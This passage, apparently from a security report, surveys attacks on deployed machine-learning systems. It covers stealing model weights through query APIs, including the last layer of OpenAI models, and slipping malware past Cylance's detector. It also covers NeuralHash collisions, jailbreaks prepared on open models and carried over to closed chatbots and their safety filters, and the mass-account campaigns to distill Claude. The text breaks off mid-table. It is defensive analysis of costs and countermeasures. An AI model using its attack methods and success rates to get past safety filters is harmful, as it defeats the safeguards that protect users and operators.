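Raff and colleagues describe much the same problem at Google. In 2011 Google presented evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its results by tracking people's searches through their browsers and browser extensions. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described. If Google was right, the queries came from Google's ordinary users, and Google could not have limited those queries without limiting their use of its search engine.

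### Why scores reveal so much

A score between 1 and 999 can carry almost ten bits of information, while a verdict of "spam" or "not spam" carries at most one, so someone copying the filter learns more from each email when the filter returns a score.

For simple models the scores are enough to calculate the weights exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on logistic regression, a common type of classifier. It computes a probability p from an input x as

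p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w is a list of weights, one for each of the d numbers in the input, and β is a constant. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Anyone who chooses x and sees p knows everything in this equation except w and β, which together contain d + 1 unknown values. Each query yields one such equation, so d + 1 queries on random inputs are almost always enough to solve for them. A model with c classes takes c × (d + 1) queries.

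Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Amazon's machine learning service, with models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits, with ten classes and 64 numbers per image, took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. On another service, BigML, they copied a decision tree for credit decisions with 1,150 queries. They used the tree's confidence scores to tell which branch an input had reached, since the scores often differ between branches and a tree has no such equation to solve.

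An owner can also round the scores, as OWASP suggests. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on logistic regression. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attacker still did far better than with no scores. Some decision trees were much harder to copy after rounding to three or four places, but rounding didn't protect two others until the scores had only two places. An owner who rounds scores therefore has to round quite severely and test the result on its own model.

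### The last layer of OpenAI's models

This kind of algebra can recover the last layer of a large language model, though the whole model is far too complicated to copy exactly this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered that layer from two of OpenAI's older models, with the company's permission.

A language model chooses each token in two stages. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The last layer, a matrix W, turns that list into one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

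scores = W · (hidden state)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the vocabulary size l is 32,000 and the hidden state size h is 4,096. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 basic lists. After someone has collected 4,096 lists from different prompts, any further list is a mixture of those already collected, so they can find h by counting how many lists it takes to reach that point. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

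OpenAI's API showed customers the log-probabilities, known as logprobs, of only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they named, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could combine the two features to bring other tokens into the top five and reconstruct the full list of scores a few at a time.

| OpenAI model | Width h | Queries and cost to find h | Queries and cost to recover W |
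|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | Under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million, $200 | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million, $800 | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths. To keep the weights secure, the researchers did not recover W from the GPT-3.5 models. They also deleted the data from the attack.

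The attack was cheap because each query was only a few tokens long, but it needed many queries, all sent to the target. A rate limit therefore matters more here than in the Proofpoint case. At 4,000 requests a minute, the limit for one current Claude model, 20 million queries would take three and a half days and 400 million would take more than two months.

An attacker's gain is modest. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered. The width gives a rough idea of the size of the whole model, which OpenAI kept secret, and the layer might help with other attacks. The result mattered more because it proved that outsiders could recover any weights at all from a commercial language model.

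### What the fix took from customers

OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model had the same weakness, changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers say only that the changes resemble the defences proposed in their paper. Most of those defences make the interface less useful to legitimate customers.

| Change | Effect on the attack | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
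| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Control over how likely chosen words are |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | Finer control, though they can still ban words |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Probabilities for text they are steering |
| Add noise to the scores | Prevents it if there is enough noise | Accurate probabilities |
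| Add fake dimensions to the last layer | Misleads the attacker about the width | Almost nothing |

Logit bias was useful to customers who wanted to limit a model's answers to a fixed set of words or a fixed format, or to imitate fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples. OpenAI had already withdrawn a related option in 2023, which let customers request the probability of every token in their own prompt. That option was useful for measuring how probable an existing text is under a model, but it would have made the attack even cheaper.

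A limit on logit-bias requests wouldn't affect most customers, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the owner would have to track every user's queries. To catch an attacker with many accounts, it would also have to pool queries across accounts, which endangers users' privacy. They add that the limit can't depend on the model's real width, because it would then reveal it.

### Copying from the final answer

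An attacker who sees only a model's decisions can still copy it by collecting inputs at which the decision changes. Another method starts with a rough copy, queries the target on the inputs the copy classifies with the least confidence, and retrains the copy on the results. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries such methods need than attacks that use confidence scores. Carlini and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models, with an attacker who could still use logit bias but saw only the chosen token.

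| Target | Queries with scores | Queries without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear yes-or-no classifiers, average | About 40 | 2,050 |
| Classifiers with several classes, average | About 260 | 26,000 |
| The classifier of handwritten digits | 650 | 65,000 |
| Language model, per token score | 0.25 | 3.7 |

For the yes-or-no classifiers, the retraining method needed only 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

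At Amazon's 2016 price, a hundredfold increase in queries would have raised the cost of copying the digit classifier only from seven cents to $6.50. The delay is a bigger obstacle. With one account and one query a minute, 650 queries take 11 hours and 65,000 take 45 days. Hiding scores and limiting the rate therefore work much better together than separately, although an attacker with 45 accounts could finish in a day.

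Copying a model exactly from its decisions becomes impractical when the model is large. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries to copy small neural networks, or 100 queries per weight. The copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs, but the researchers doubted that copying this way would save an attacker any money. At the same ratio, copying a language model with seven billion weights would take 700 billion queries.

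An attacker who wants to get past a filter often needs only a rough copy of it. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which copies that matched the target only about 80% of the time were good enough to prepare attacks that also worked on the target.

A competitor may want the model's abilities in only one area. Raff and colleagues describe researchers who copied a commercial translation service by sending it sentences and training on the translations. The copy performed as well as the original but covered only one pair of languages. Because such services cover more than 100 languages, Raff and colleagues note that a full copy would mean repeating the work over 5,000 times. They conclude that a thief might as well build a translator from scratch, but their argument is weaker if the thief needs only one pair.

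Researchers have since copied many other kinds of model. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of what makes copying succeed, cites attacks on language models, models that turn one image into another, and agents trained by reinforcement learning. It also argues that earlier work overstated some factors behind successful copying and understated others, so an owner should be wary of assuming that an attacker needs at least as many queries as were reported in 2016.

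The owner of a translator or chatbot can't hide the final answer, because customers are paying for it. OpenAI could restrict logprobs and still sell a useful product, but it couldn't withhold the text. The later campaigns to copy Claude collected that kind of output.

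## Cylance and Apple's NeuralHash, two models shipped to the user's device

Proofpoint and OpenAI ran their models on their own or their customers' servers, so outsiders had to collect outputs before they could copy anything. A company that ships the model inside its product gives a copy to every customer, including attackers. Attackers can then test an attack as often as they like without querying the company, so a rate limit has no effect on them. Companies still ship models this way because an antivirus program has to work offline and many users don't want to send private photos to a server.

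### How two researchers got malware past Cylance

Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019 for $1.4 billion, sold an antivirus program called PROTECT. It ran on the customer's computer and relied mainly on a neural network that scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, bought a copy in 2019 and reverse-engineered it.

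Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes an attack on Cylance's malware detector. The detector's neural network classified a file using 7,000 features, many of which depended on the text inside the file. The product also contained a short list of trusted programs, including a popular online game, probably because the detector had been blocking legitimate software. The researchers correctly guessed that training had biased the network towards text from such programs. When they added text from the game to malicious files, most of the files passed, and the malware still worked.

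| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten leading malware programs of May 2019 | All passed |
| 384 other malicious files | About 84% passed |
| The same 384 files, with a stronger version of the trick | 88.54% passed |
| Cylance's internal tests | 50% success |

The average score of the 384 files rose from −920 to 630, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The researchers also ran some of the altered files on a machine running PROTECT to see whether it would catch them by their behaviour, and it didn't.

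CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives the company's lower figure of 50%. The gap between 50% and 84% hardly matters to an attacker with a copy of the product, who can test each file on it and send only those that pass. Nearly all of these will also get past a victim's copy of the same version.

Repeating the attack took almost no skill, though finding it took some. Ashkenazy and Zini say they are not AI experts, but they had long experience bypassing antivirus products. The CERT Coordination Center warned that even unsophisticated attackers could apply the trick to any program they had.

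### How well the fix worked

The researchers disclosed the bypass on 18 July 2019. Three days later BlackBerry (2019) disputed that it was universal and announced three changes. The program would check for signs that someone had manipulated a file's features, the model would detect when certain features carried too much weight, and BlackBerry had removed the features most open to tampering. The company had already fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised to update customers' computers within days.

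On 6 September 2019, BlackBerry published *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated*. SE Labs, a testing firm, had altered common malware using the researchers' technique and some others, and the updated PROTECT blocked every variation. BlackBerry commissioned the test, and its summary doesn't include the number of files SE Labs used. A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that the technique still worked on the home edition, a separate product, seven weeks after the disclosure.

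The CERT Coordination Center doubted that the fix would stop similar attacks. It expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features, because people had fooled comparable neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. But it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as on the network or mail server.

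### Why Raff and colleagues wanted a hardened model here

Anyone can buy an antivirus program and study it. Raff and colleagues usually dismiss white-box attacks as impractical, but they call robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies for Cylance. Malware writers also have an obvious reason to attack Cylance, so p, the share of attacks in the break-even formula, is likely to be high.

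They also note that malware authors can get past antivirus programs by "packing", which means using off-the-shelf tools to disguise a program's contents. If so, hardening the network closes only one route. But Skylight Cyber found packing less convenient because it complicates an attack and can cause compatibility problems, whereas the text from the game worked on almost anything. Hardening would at least have removed the easier method.

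Cylance wouldn't necessarily have needed general adversarial training. Raff and colleagues argue that a defence built for a particular problem can be much stronger and cost less, and they give malware detection as an example. A designer can constrain a detector so that adding content to a file can only make it look more suspicious, in which case adding text from a game wouldn't help an attacker.

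This causes more false positives, since the detector can no longer use familiar text to clear a legitimate program. Ashkenazy told Vice that Cylance had favoured games for a reason and couldn't easily retrain the model without blocking them again. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, thought retraining wouldn't take long.

### How outsiders extracted NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud. They would do this by comparing hashes, which are fingerprints of the photos. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so a criminal could avoid a match by saving the picture again. Apple's NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a photo.

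Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, explain how it works. A small neural network, with 1.8 million weights, turns the photo into a list of 128 numbers, z. The phone then computes 96 bits from that list:

bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each bᵢ is a fixed list of 128 numbers that defines a dividing line through the space of possible photos, and the bit records which side the photo is on. Similar photos usually fall on the same side of almost every line. Anyone who has the network can use its gradient to calculate how to alter a photo so that it crosses a chosen line.

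NeuralHash was already on people's phones. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a GitHub user published a reconstruction of it taken from iOS 14.3. Motherboard, quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), dates the publication to Wednesday 18 August, while The Verge, quoted by OSNews, says Tuesday. Within hours, someone else had made a collision, which is a pair of different images with the same hash.

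Struppek and colleagues extracted the NeuralHash network from a Mac and tested it on 10,000 photos. They used pictures of dogs as a stand-in for the secret database.

| Aim of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Make a harmless photo match an entry in the database | 90.81% |
| Change a photo's hash so that it no longer matches | 100% |

The second attack took about five calculation steps per photo and made changes that people could hardly see. It still succeeded every time when the researchers required half of the hash's bits to change. Ordinary photo editing also changed many bits, so someone without access to the network could evade NeuralHash, though with more visible changes.

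The first figure comes from a test that was easier for the attacker than a real attempt would be. For each photo, the researchers aimed at the closest of 20,580 hashes. Apple encrypted its database, so an outsider would know only the hashes of illegal images they already had, and might have to aim at a distant one.

### What stood behind the phone

Apple told Motherboard that the extracted version of NeuralHash wasn't the final one and that a private check on its servers would follow the check on the phone. Apple's security review (2021) describes the sequence. The phone attaches an encrypted record to each photo but cannot determine whether the photo matched. Apple's servers can read the records of matching photos only after an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. The servers then compare low-resolution copies with the database using a second, independent hash, which Apple added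 to catch forged matches. People review any remaining matches before Apple reports anyone.

In Apple's tests, NeuralHash wrongly matched three of 100 million ordinary photos. Apple assumed a higher rate of one error per million photos to be safe, and wanted less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. If the errors are independent, a threshold of 30 matches achieves that for libraries of up to almost six million photos.

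NeuralHash produces accidental collisions more often on photos of faces than on other photos. For their 2026 paper *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed about 200,000 celebrity portraits and found the first accidental collision after about 70,000. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion images. They found no collisions among a similar number of photos without people. Apple reproduced all their results.

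The threshold still helps. They estimate that for faces NeuralHash is only as good as an ideal hash of about 31 bits. If a database held 100,000 celebrity portraits, about one in 17,000 new portraits would match one by accident. Someone with 50,000 portraits would have about three false matches, far below the threshold of 30. The real database and real photo libraries differ from celebrity portraits, so the true number could be higher or lower.

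A deliberate attacker could get past the threshold more easily. At a success rate of 90.81%, 30 forged matches take about 33 attempts. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that anyone who has an image from the database can compute its NeuralHash and so knows which hash to match. They can't compute the second hash, because it never leaves Apple's servers. Roboflow, a company that sells image-recognition tools, ran one of the early collisions through CLIP, a public model from OpenAI, which easily distinguished the two images. That is a small demonstration, but fooling two different models with one image should be much harder than fooling one, particularly if the attacker can't test against the second.

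The second hash does not prevent evasion, because Apple's servers can open the records only of photos that matched on the phone. A photo altered to avoid a match never reaches the second check. Apple's design therefore protects innocent users from forged accusations much better than it detects criminals who know how to alter their photos.

Apple never switched the system on. It postponed the launch in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). In 2023 Apple said it feared the system would create new openings for data thieves and lead to demands for bulk surveillance of other encrypted services, IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports. These reasons had little to do with collisions. Critics had warned from the start that governments could press Apple to search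 for other kinds of images. NeuralHash stayed on Apple's devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say its current purpose is undisclosed.

### Harden the model, hide it or check again on a server

A company that ships a model to users' devices can try to make the model harder to fool, hide it from the devices' owners, or run a second check on its own servers.

| Choice | What the attacker can still do | Main costs |
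|---|---|---|
| Harden the model | Study it offline and look for remaining weak spots | Training, accuracy, false positives |
| Run it in protected hardware | Try inputs without limit, if the result is visible | Slower operation, fewer supported devices, less outside scrutiny |
| Check again on a server | Evade the first check, if the server sees only what it flags | Connection, delay, staff, privacy |

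Hardening a model works even when the device is offline, but it has to withstand the strongest kind of attacker, one who has the model itself. The best hardened image classifiers still fail against about a quarter of white-box attacks, and an attacker can test attempts privately and use only the ones that succeed. Hardening is more useful if it makes a whole type of change ineffective, as when a malware detector ignores harmless text added to a file.

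Encrypting the file isn't enough to hide the model. Cylance encrypted its model, but the key was in the product. The researchers didn't need the key to score files, because they could call the product's own scoring function. Protected hardware hides the model better. It is a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the device, including the operating system, can't read. The weights stay encrypted everywhere else, so the attacker can't compute gradients from them.

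Attackers can still experiment. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), a study of image matching on phones, assumes that an attacker can compute as many hashes as needed without any of them reaching the server. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found NeuralHash collisions without needing to know how it works, and they got similar results for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash. Microsoft never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but leaked code lets outsiders compute its hashes.

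A photo matcher could also hide its results by computing the hash and encrypting the record inside the protected hardware. An antivirus program can't, because the user sees whether it blocks a file. Hiding everything would have undermined one of Apple's main assurances to the public, that independent researchers could inspect the code on the phone and confirm what it searched for.

Protected hardware usually slows a model down. How much depends on the model and the chip, so the company has to time its own model on the devices it supports. Suppose hashing a photo takes 20 milliseconds normally and 60 in protected hardware. A library of 50,000 photos would then take 50 minutes instead of 17, which hardly matters if the phone does it overnight. A threefold slowdown could be unacceptable in an antivirus program that makes the user wait before opening a file.

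A check on a server is the hardest of the three for an attacker to study, and the company can update it immediately. BlackBerry fixed its server-side scoring within three days, while the home edition was still vulnerable seven weeks later. But the server's scoring needed the same fix, which suggests it shared the weakness of the model on customers' computers. A second check adds little if the same input fools both, so it should use a different model or method, as Apple's second hash did.

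The server also has to receive the inputs that the model on the device might miss. To catch altered photos, Apple would have had to run the second hash on every photo, which would have given its servers access to all of them, and the system was designed to avoid that. An antivirus company has an easier choice, because most files on a computer are common programs that it already knows. It could upload only the unfamiliar files, including those its own detector has cleared. Users would wait longer the first time they launched a new program, and a business would have to accept that some of its private files would be uploaded.

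## Attacks prepared on open models and used on closed chatbots

An attacker can use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, to prepare an attack on a closed chatbot, which runs only on its owner's servers. The attacker needs neither the chatbot's weights nor a copy trained on its outputs, like the one made of Proofpoint's filter.

Researchers have measured success rates from almost zero to 90% for attacks prepared on open models and used on closed chatbots. A rate limit can be valuable when few attempts succeed, but it is useless when 90% do.

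### The results of 2023 and how they have aged

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to compute strings of text that made the models more likely to answer forbidden requests. They prepared three strings on versions of two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and joined them into a longer fourth string. They then tried the strings on companies' chatbots with 388 harmful requests.

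| Chatbot | Request alone | Best short string | At least one of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figures overstate how often a single answer would comply, because Zou and colleagues collected eight answers to each request and counted a success if any of them complied. Success on the closed chatbots rose during the first half of the computation used to prepare the attack strings and then fell, probably because the strings began to fit peculiarities of the surrogate models.

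Strings of this kind do much worse on later models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tested an improved version prepared on Vicuna and reports 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found inconsistent transfer even among 13 open models. The 2023 results are still good evidence that transfer is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often this kind of attack works on a current chatbot.

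### Attacks that still transfer

Other kinds of attack have transferred better between models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prepared attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and used them on other models without adapting them. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had worked on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them word for word.

| Closed model | Surrogate | Success rate |
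|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-14B | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss-120B | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120B | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | gpt-oss-120B | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | gpt-oss-120B | 90% |

In both studies the attacks worked least often on Anthropic's models. *ContextualJailbreak* attributes this to Anthropic's training. Wu and colleagues point out that filters in front of the model, its size and its training could each explain the pattern, and that their experiments can't separate these causes.

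The 70% for GPT-5 is a lenient count because it includes answers that a competent person could use with a little more research. Only seven of the 40 attacks produced an answer with the highest harm score. All 40 had earned the highest score on the surrogate, so the 70% excludes requests on which the search had failed. Wu and colleagues also started from prompts that already worked fairly often. On one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, 21% succeeded before optimisation and 41% afterwards, so the starting prompts may account for some of the successes on closed models as well.

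The surrogate and the target don't seem to need to come from the same company. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5, but the attacks worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5. The strength of the surrogate may matter more. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120B worked 70% of the time on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, while only 2% of those found on Qwen3-8B worked on gpt-oss-120B. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that strings transferred better from a model with stronger safety training to a weaker one than the other way round.

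### A chatbot behind filters

Many closed chatbots also have screening classifiers, so an attack has to get past several models. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system built from open models, with Qwen3-14B as the chatbot and classifiers based on Google's Gemma 2. Existing attacks failed completely on a set of especially dangerous requests. The researchers then developed an attack on each component in turn and combined the attacks.

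| | Prepared on the target | Prepared mainly on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that succeeded within 40 tries | 71% | 33% |
| Computing for the preparation | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |

The attacker in the first column had black-box access and could also see which component had blocked each request. A single run of the search against the first classifier had 1,024 rounds, each tested on 16 requests, which makes at least 16,000 queries, and the researchers did 20 runs. A low rate limit or a watchful owner could hinder an attack that needs so many queries. The transferred attack needed only the 40 final tries for each harmful request.

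The 33% figure depended partly on access that outsiders usually lack. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best candidates by testing them on each of the target's classifiers separately. They expect that an attacker could test combinations on the whole system instead, but that would take extra queries. In other respects the test favoured the defender, because the classifiers blocked 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate, and only the most harmful answers counted as successes.

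McKenzie and colleagues give owners different advice for the two attacks. An owner can hinder the attack with direct access by making every refusal look the same, whichever component caused it. The transferred attack is harder to prevent. They recommend keeping the classifiers and any closely related models private, and training the classifiers on private data so that they differ from public models. A company that follows this advice cannot sell its classifier as a separate moderation service. The transferred attack would also have failed against a classifier that checks the answer while the chatbot is still writing it.

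### When almost nothing transfers

Unlike text attacks, image attacks transferred poorly between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that accept pictures and text. They computed images that made one model, or several at once, answer harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to prepare them and on almost no others, even when two models shared an image-processing network or a language model.

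Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between models that started from identical weights and were then trained on slightly different data, and between versions of one model saved at different points in training. An image was also more likely to work against a chosen target if it was prepared on a larger group of very similar models. These results are therefore less reassuring for a company that builds its product by lightly retraining a public model than for one that trains its own model from the beginning.

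Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why image attacks transfer so badly, but they suggest that an image may offer too many ways to fit the attack to one particular model. They tested only attacks computed from the models' gradients, so other image attacks might transfer better.

### The gap in capability

Closed chatbots are often more capable than the open models available to attackers, which may protect them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to persuade another to answer harmful requests. The attacking model saw the target's replies and had up to 25 tries per request. The study shows how well a weaker model can attack a stronger one, though it didn't test transfer attacks.

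They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score, t the target's and s the share of requests that succeed, their typical result was

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × g − 0.79, where g = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

Panfilov and colleagues' best attacker scored about 62%. The formula predicts that it would succeed on 31% of requests against a target with the same score, but only 7% against a target that scores 82%. They recommend testing existing chatbots again whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, because the attacker's score, *a*, increases and the chatbots become easier to attack.

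Capability doesn't fully predict which attacks will work. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their capability scores implied, which the researchers attribute to intensive safety training. Small models can also write attacks that work on much stronger ones. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks written by Qwen3-8B worked 70% of the time on GPT-5, helped by having been developed against gpt-oss-120B first.

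### How many attempts an attacker needs

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, whatever happened in the others. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt | Average attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance | Average time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 8 | 3 minutes |
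| 0.085 | 12 | 34 | 12 minutes |
| 0.005 | 200 | 598 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | About 17 hours |

The two middle rows use rates from a public prompt injection contest. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attacked these models directly, so the rates are only examples of a possible chance of success per attempt.

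No usable request limit stops an attacker whose attempts each have a one-in-three chance of success, because ordinary customers also send three messages in a conversation. If the chance is one in a thousand, the attacker needs about a thousand attempts, which take most of a day at a limit of one request a minute but 15 seconds at 4,000 a minute. Suspending accounts after ten blocked requests would hinder this attacker more. If the owner detects every failed attempt, the attacker uses up about 100 accounts.

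McKenzie and colleagues found that 33% of requests succeeded within 40 tries, so their figure doesn't belong in the first row. If all requests were equally hard and the tries independent, the chance per try would be 1 − 0.67^(1/40), or about 1%, and the attacker would need about 100 tries on average. But the figure could also be 33% if a third of the requests succeeded almost immediately and the rest never did.

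The evidence suggests that attempts are far from independent. Three of the strings that Zou and colleagues tried on GPT-4 worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If their successes had been independent, at least one of the three would have worked on 65% of requests. Even with a fourth string included, at least one worked on only 46.9%, so the strings must often have succeeded and failed on the same requests.

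The search on gpt-oss-120B shows the same thing over many attempts. It succeeded on 40% of requests within ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent and the requests equally hard, it would have succeeded on 92% within 50. It reached only 74%, even though it used the results of earlier failures. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* offers an explanation: success depends on the target, the request and the string, and some requests and strings succeed much more often than others.

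The contest results are also uneven. Some strategies worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They don't give the share of all Qwen attacks that failed to transfer, so we can't estimate the transfer rate from these 95.

This makes a rate limit less useful than the table implies. A prepared attack that suits the request and the chatbot may work on the first try, before any limit applies, while one that doesn't may fail even if repeated a thousand times. The limit matters most against an attacker who has many different attacks, each with a small chance of working, and must try them on the target to find out which works.

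### Counting computing instead of queries

Counting attempts also ignores the work that goes into each one. An attacker can send a ready-made text in a second or spend hours of computing on a single request. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) therefore measures attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they take. A model with N weights needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens. The total includes the operations of the target, any model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers.

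They then calculate how much computing an attack has used per request, on average, by the time it has succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
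| Calculation from the target's weights | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |

Using a larger model made the most expensive attack much more expensive but gave little protection against the cheap ones. After ten steps, the templates had worked on 94% of requests to the larger model.

Safety training had uneven effects too. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took about 16% more computing to attack with templates and 43% more with rewriting. But the attack that uses the weights succeeded on half of the requests, which it had never done on the ordinary version. The computing needed to attack the safer version also varied about fivefold by subject, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least, so an average can hide a weak spot in the area an owner cares about most.

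Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried transferring attacks from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed chatbot. Success rose quickly to 15% and then levelled off, so more computing on the same surrogate would probably not have helped. The amount of computing the attacker needs depends mainly on the size of the surrogate, which the attacker chooses. For the same text, a model with half a billion weights needs a sixteenth of the computing of one with eight billion. An owner can't increase the computing needed for this preparation by enlarging its own chatbot, though a larger chatbot may make the attack less likely to work.

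These attacks cost little. Running the most expensive one on all 200 requests took three to ten hours on one GPU, or one to three minutes per request. Even the 507 GPU-hours that McKenzie and colleagues used would cost about $1,500 at $3 an hour. That wouldn't deter a serious attacker, so for models of this size the measure is better for comparing defences than for predicting which attackers will give up.

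Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with up to eight billion weights, and attacks on the largest chatbots could cost more. They tested no attacks adapted to a particular defence, and their count leaves out the attacker's own time. Part of the count is the computing done by the target model. On a hosted chatbot, the owner runs that computing and the attacker pays for it through the price per token.

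## The campaigns to copy Claude through thousands of accounts

Copying a chatbot by distillation requires that chatbot's own answers, often millions of them, and every request goes through the owner's servers. A rate limit should therefore be more useful against distillation than against a transfer attack, where the attacker can prepare a jailbreak on a different model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several campaigns to copy Claude. Limits on individual accounts were little help because the copiers had thousands of accounts.

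### The three disclosures

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

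MiniMax and Moonshot wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding and at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. DeepSeek wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, to get scores for training its own model, and rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

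The second disclosure was a letter to US lawmakers in June. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What it sought or did |
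|---|---|---|---|
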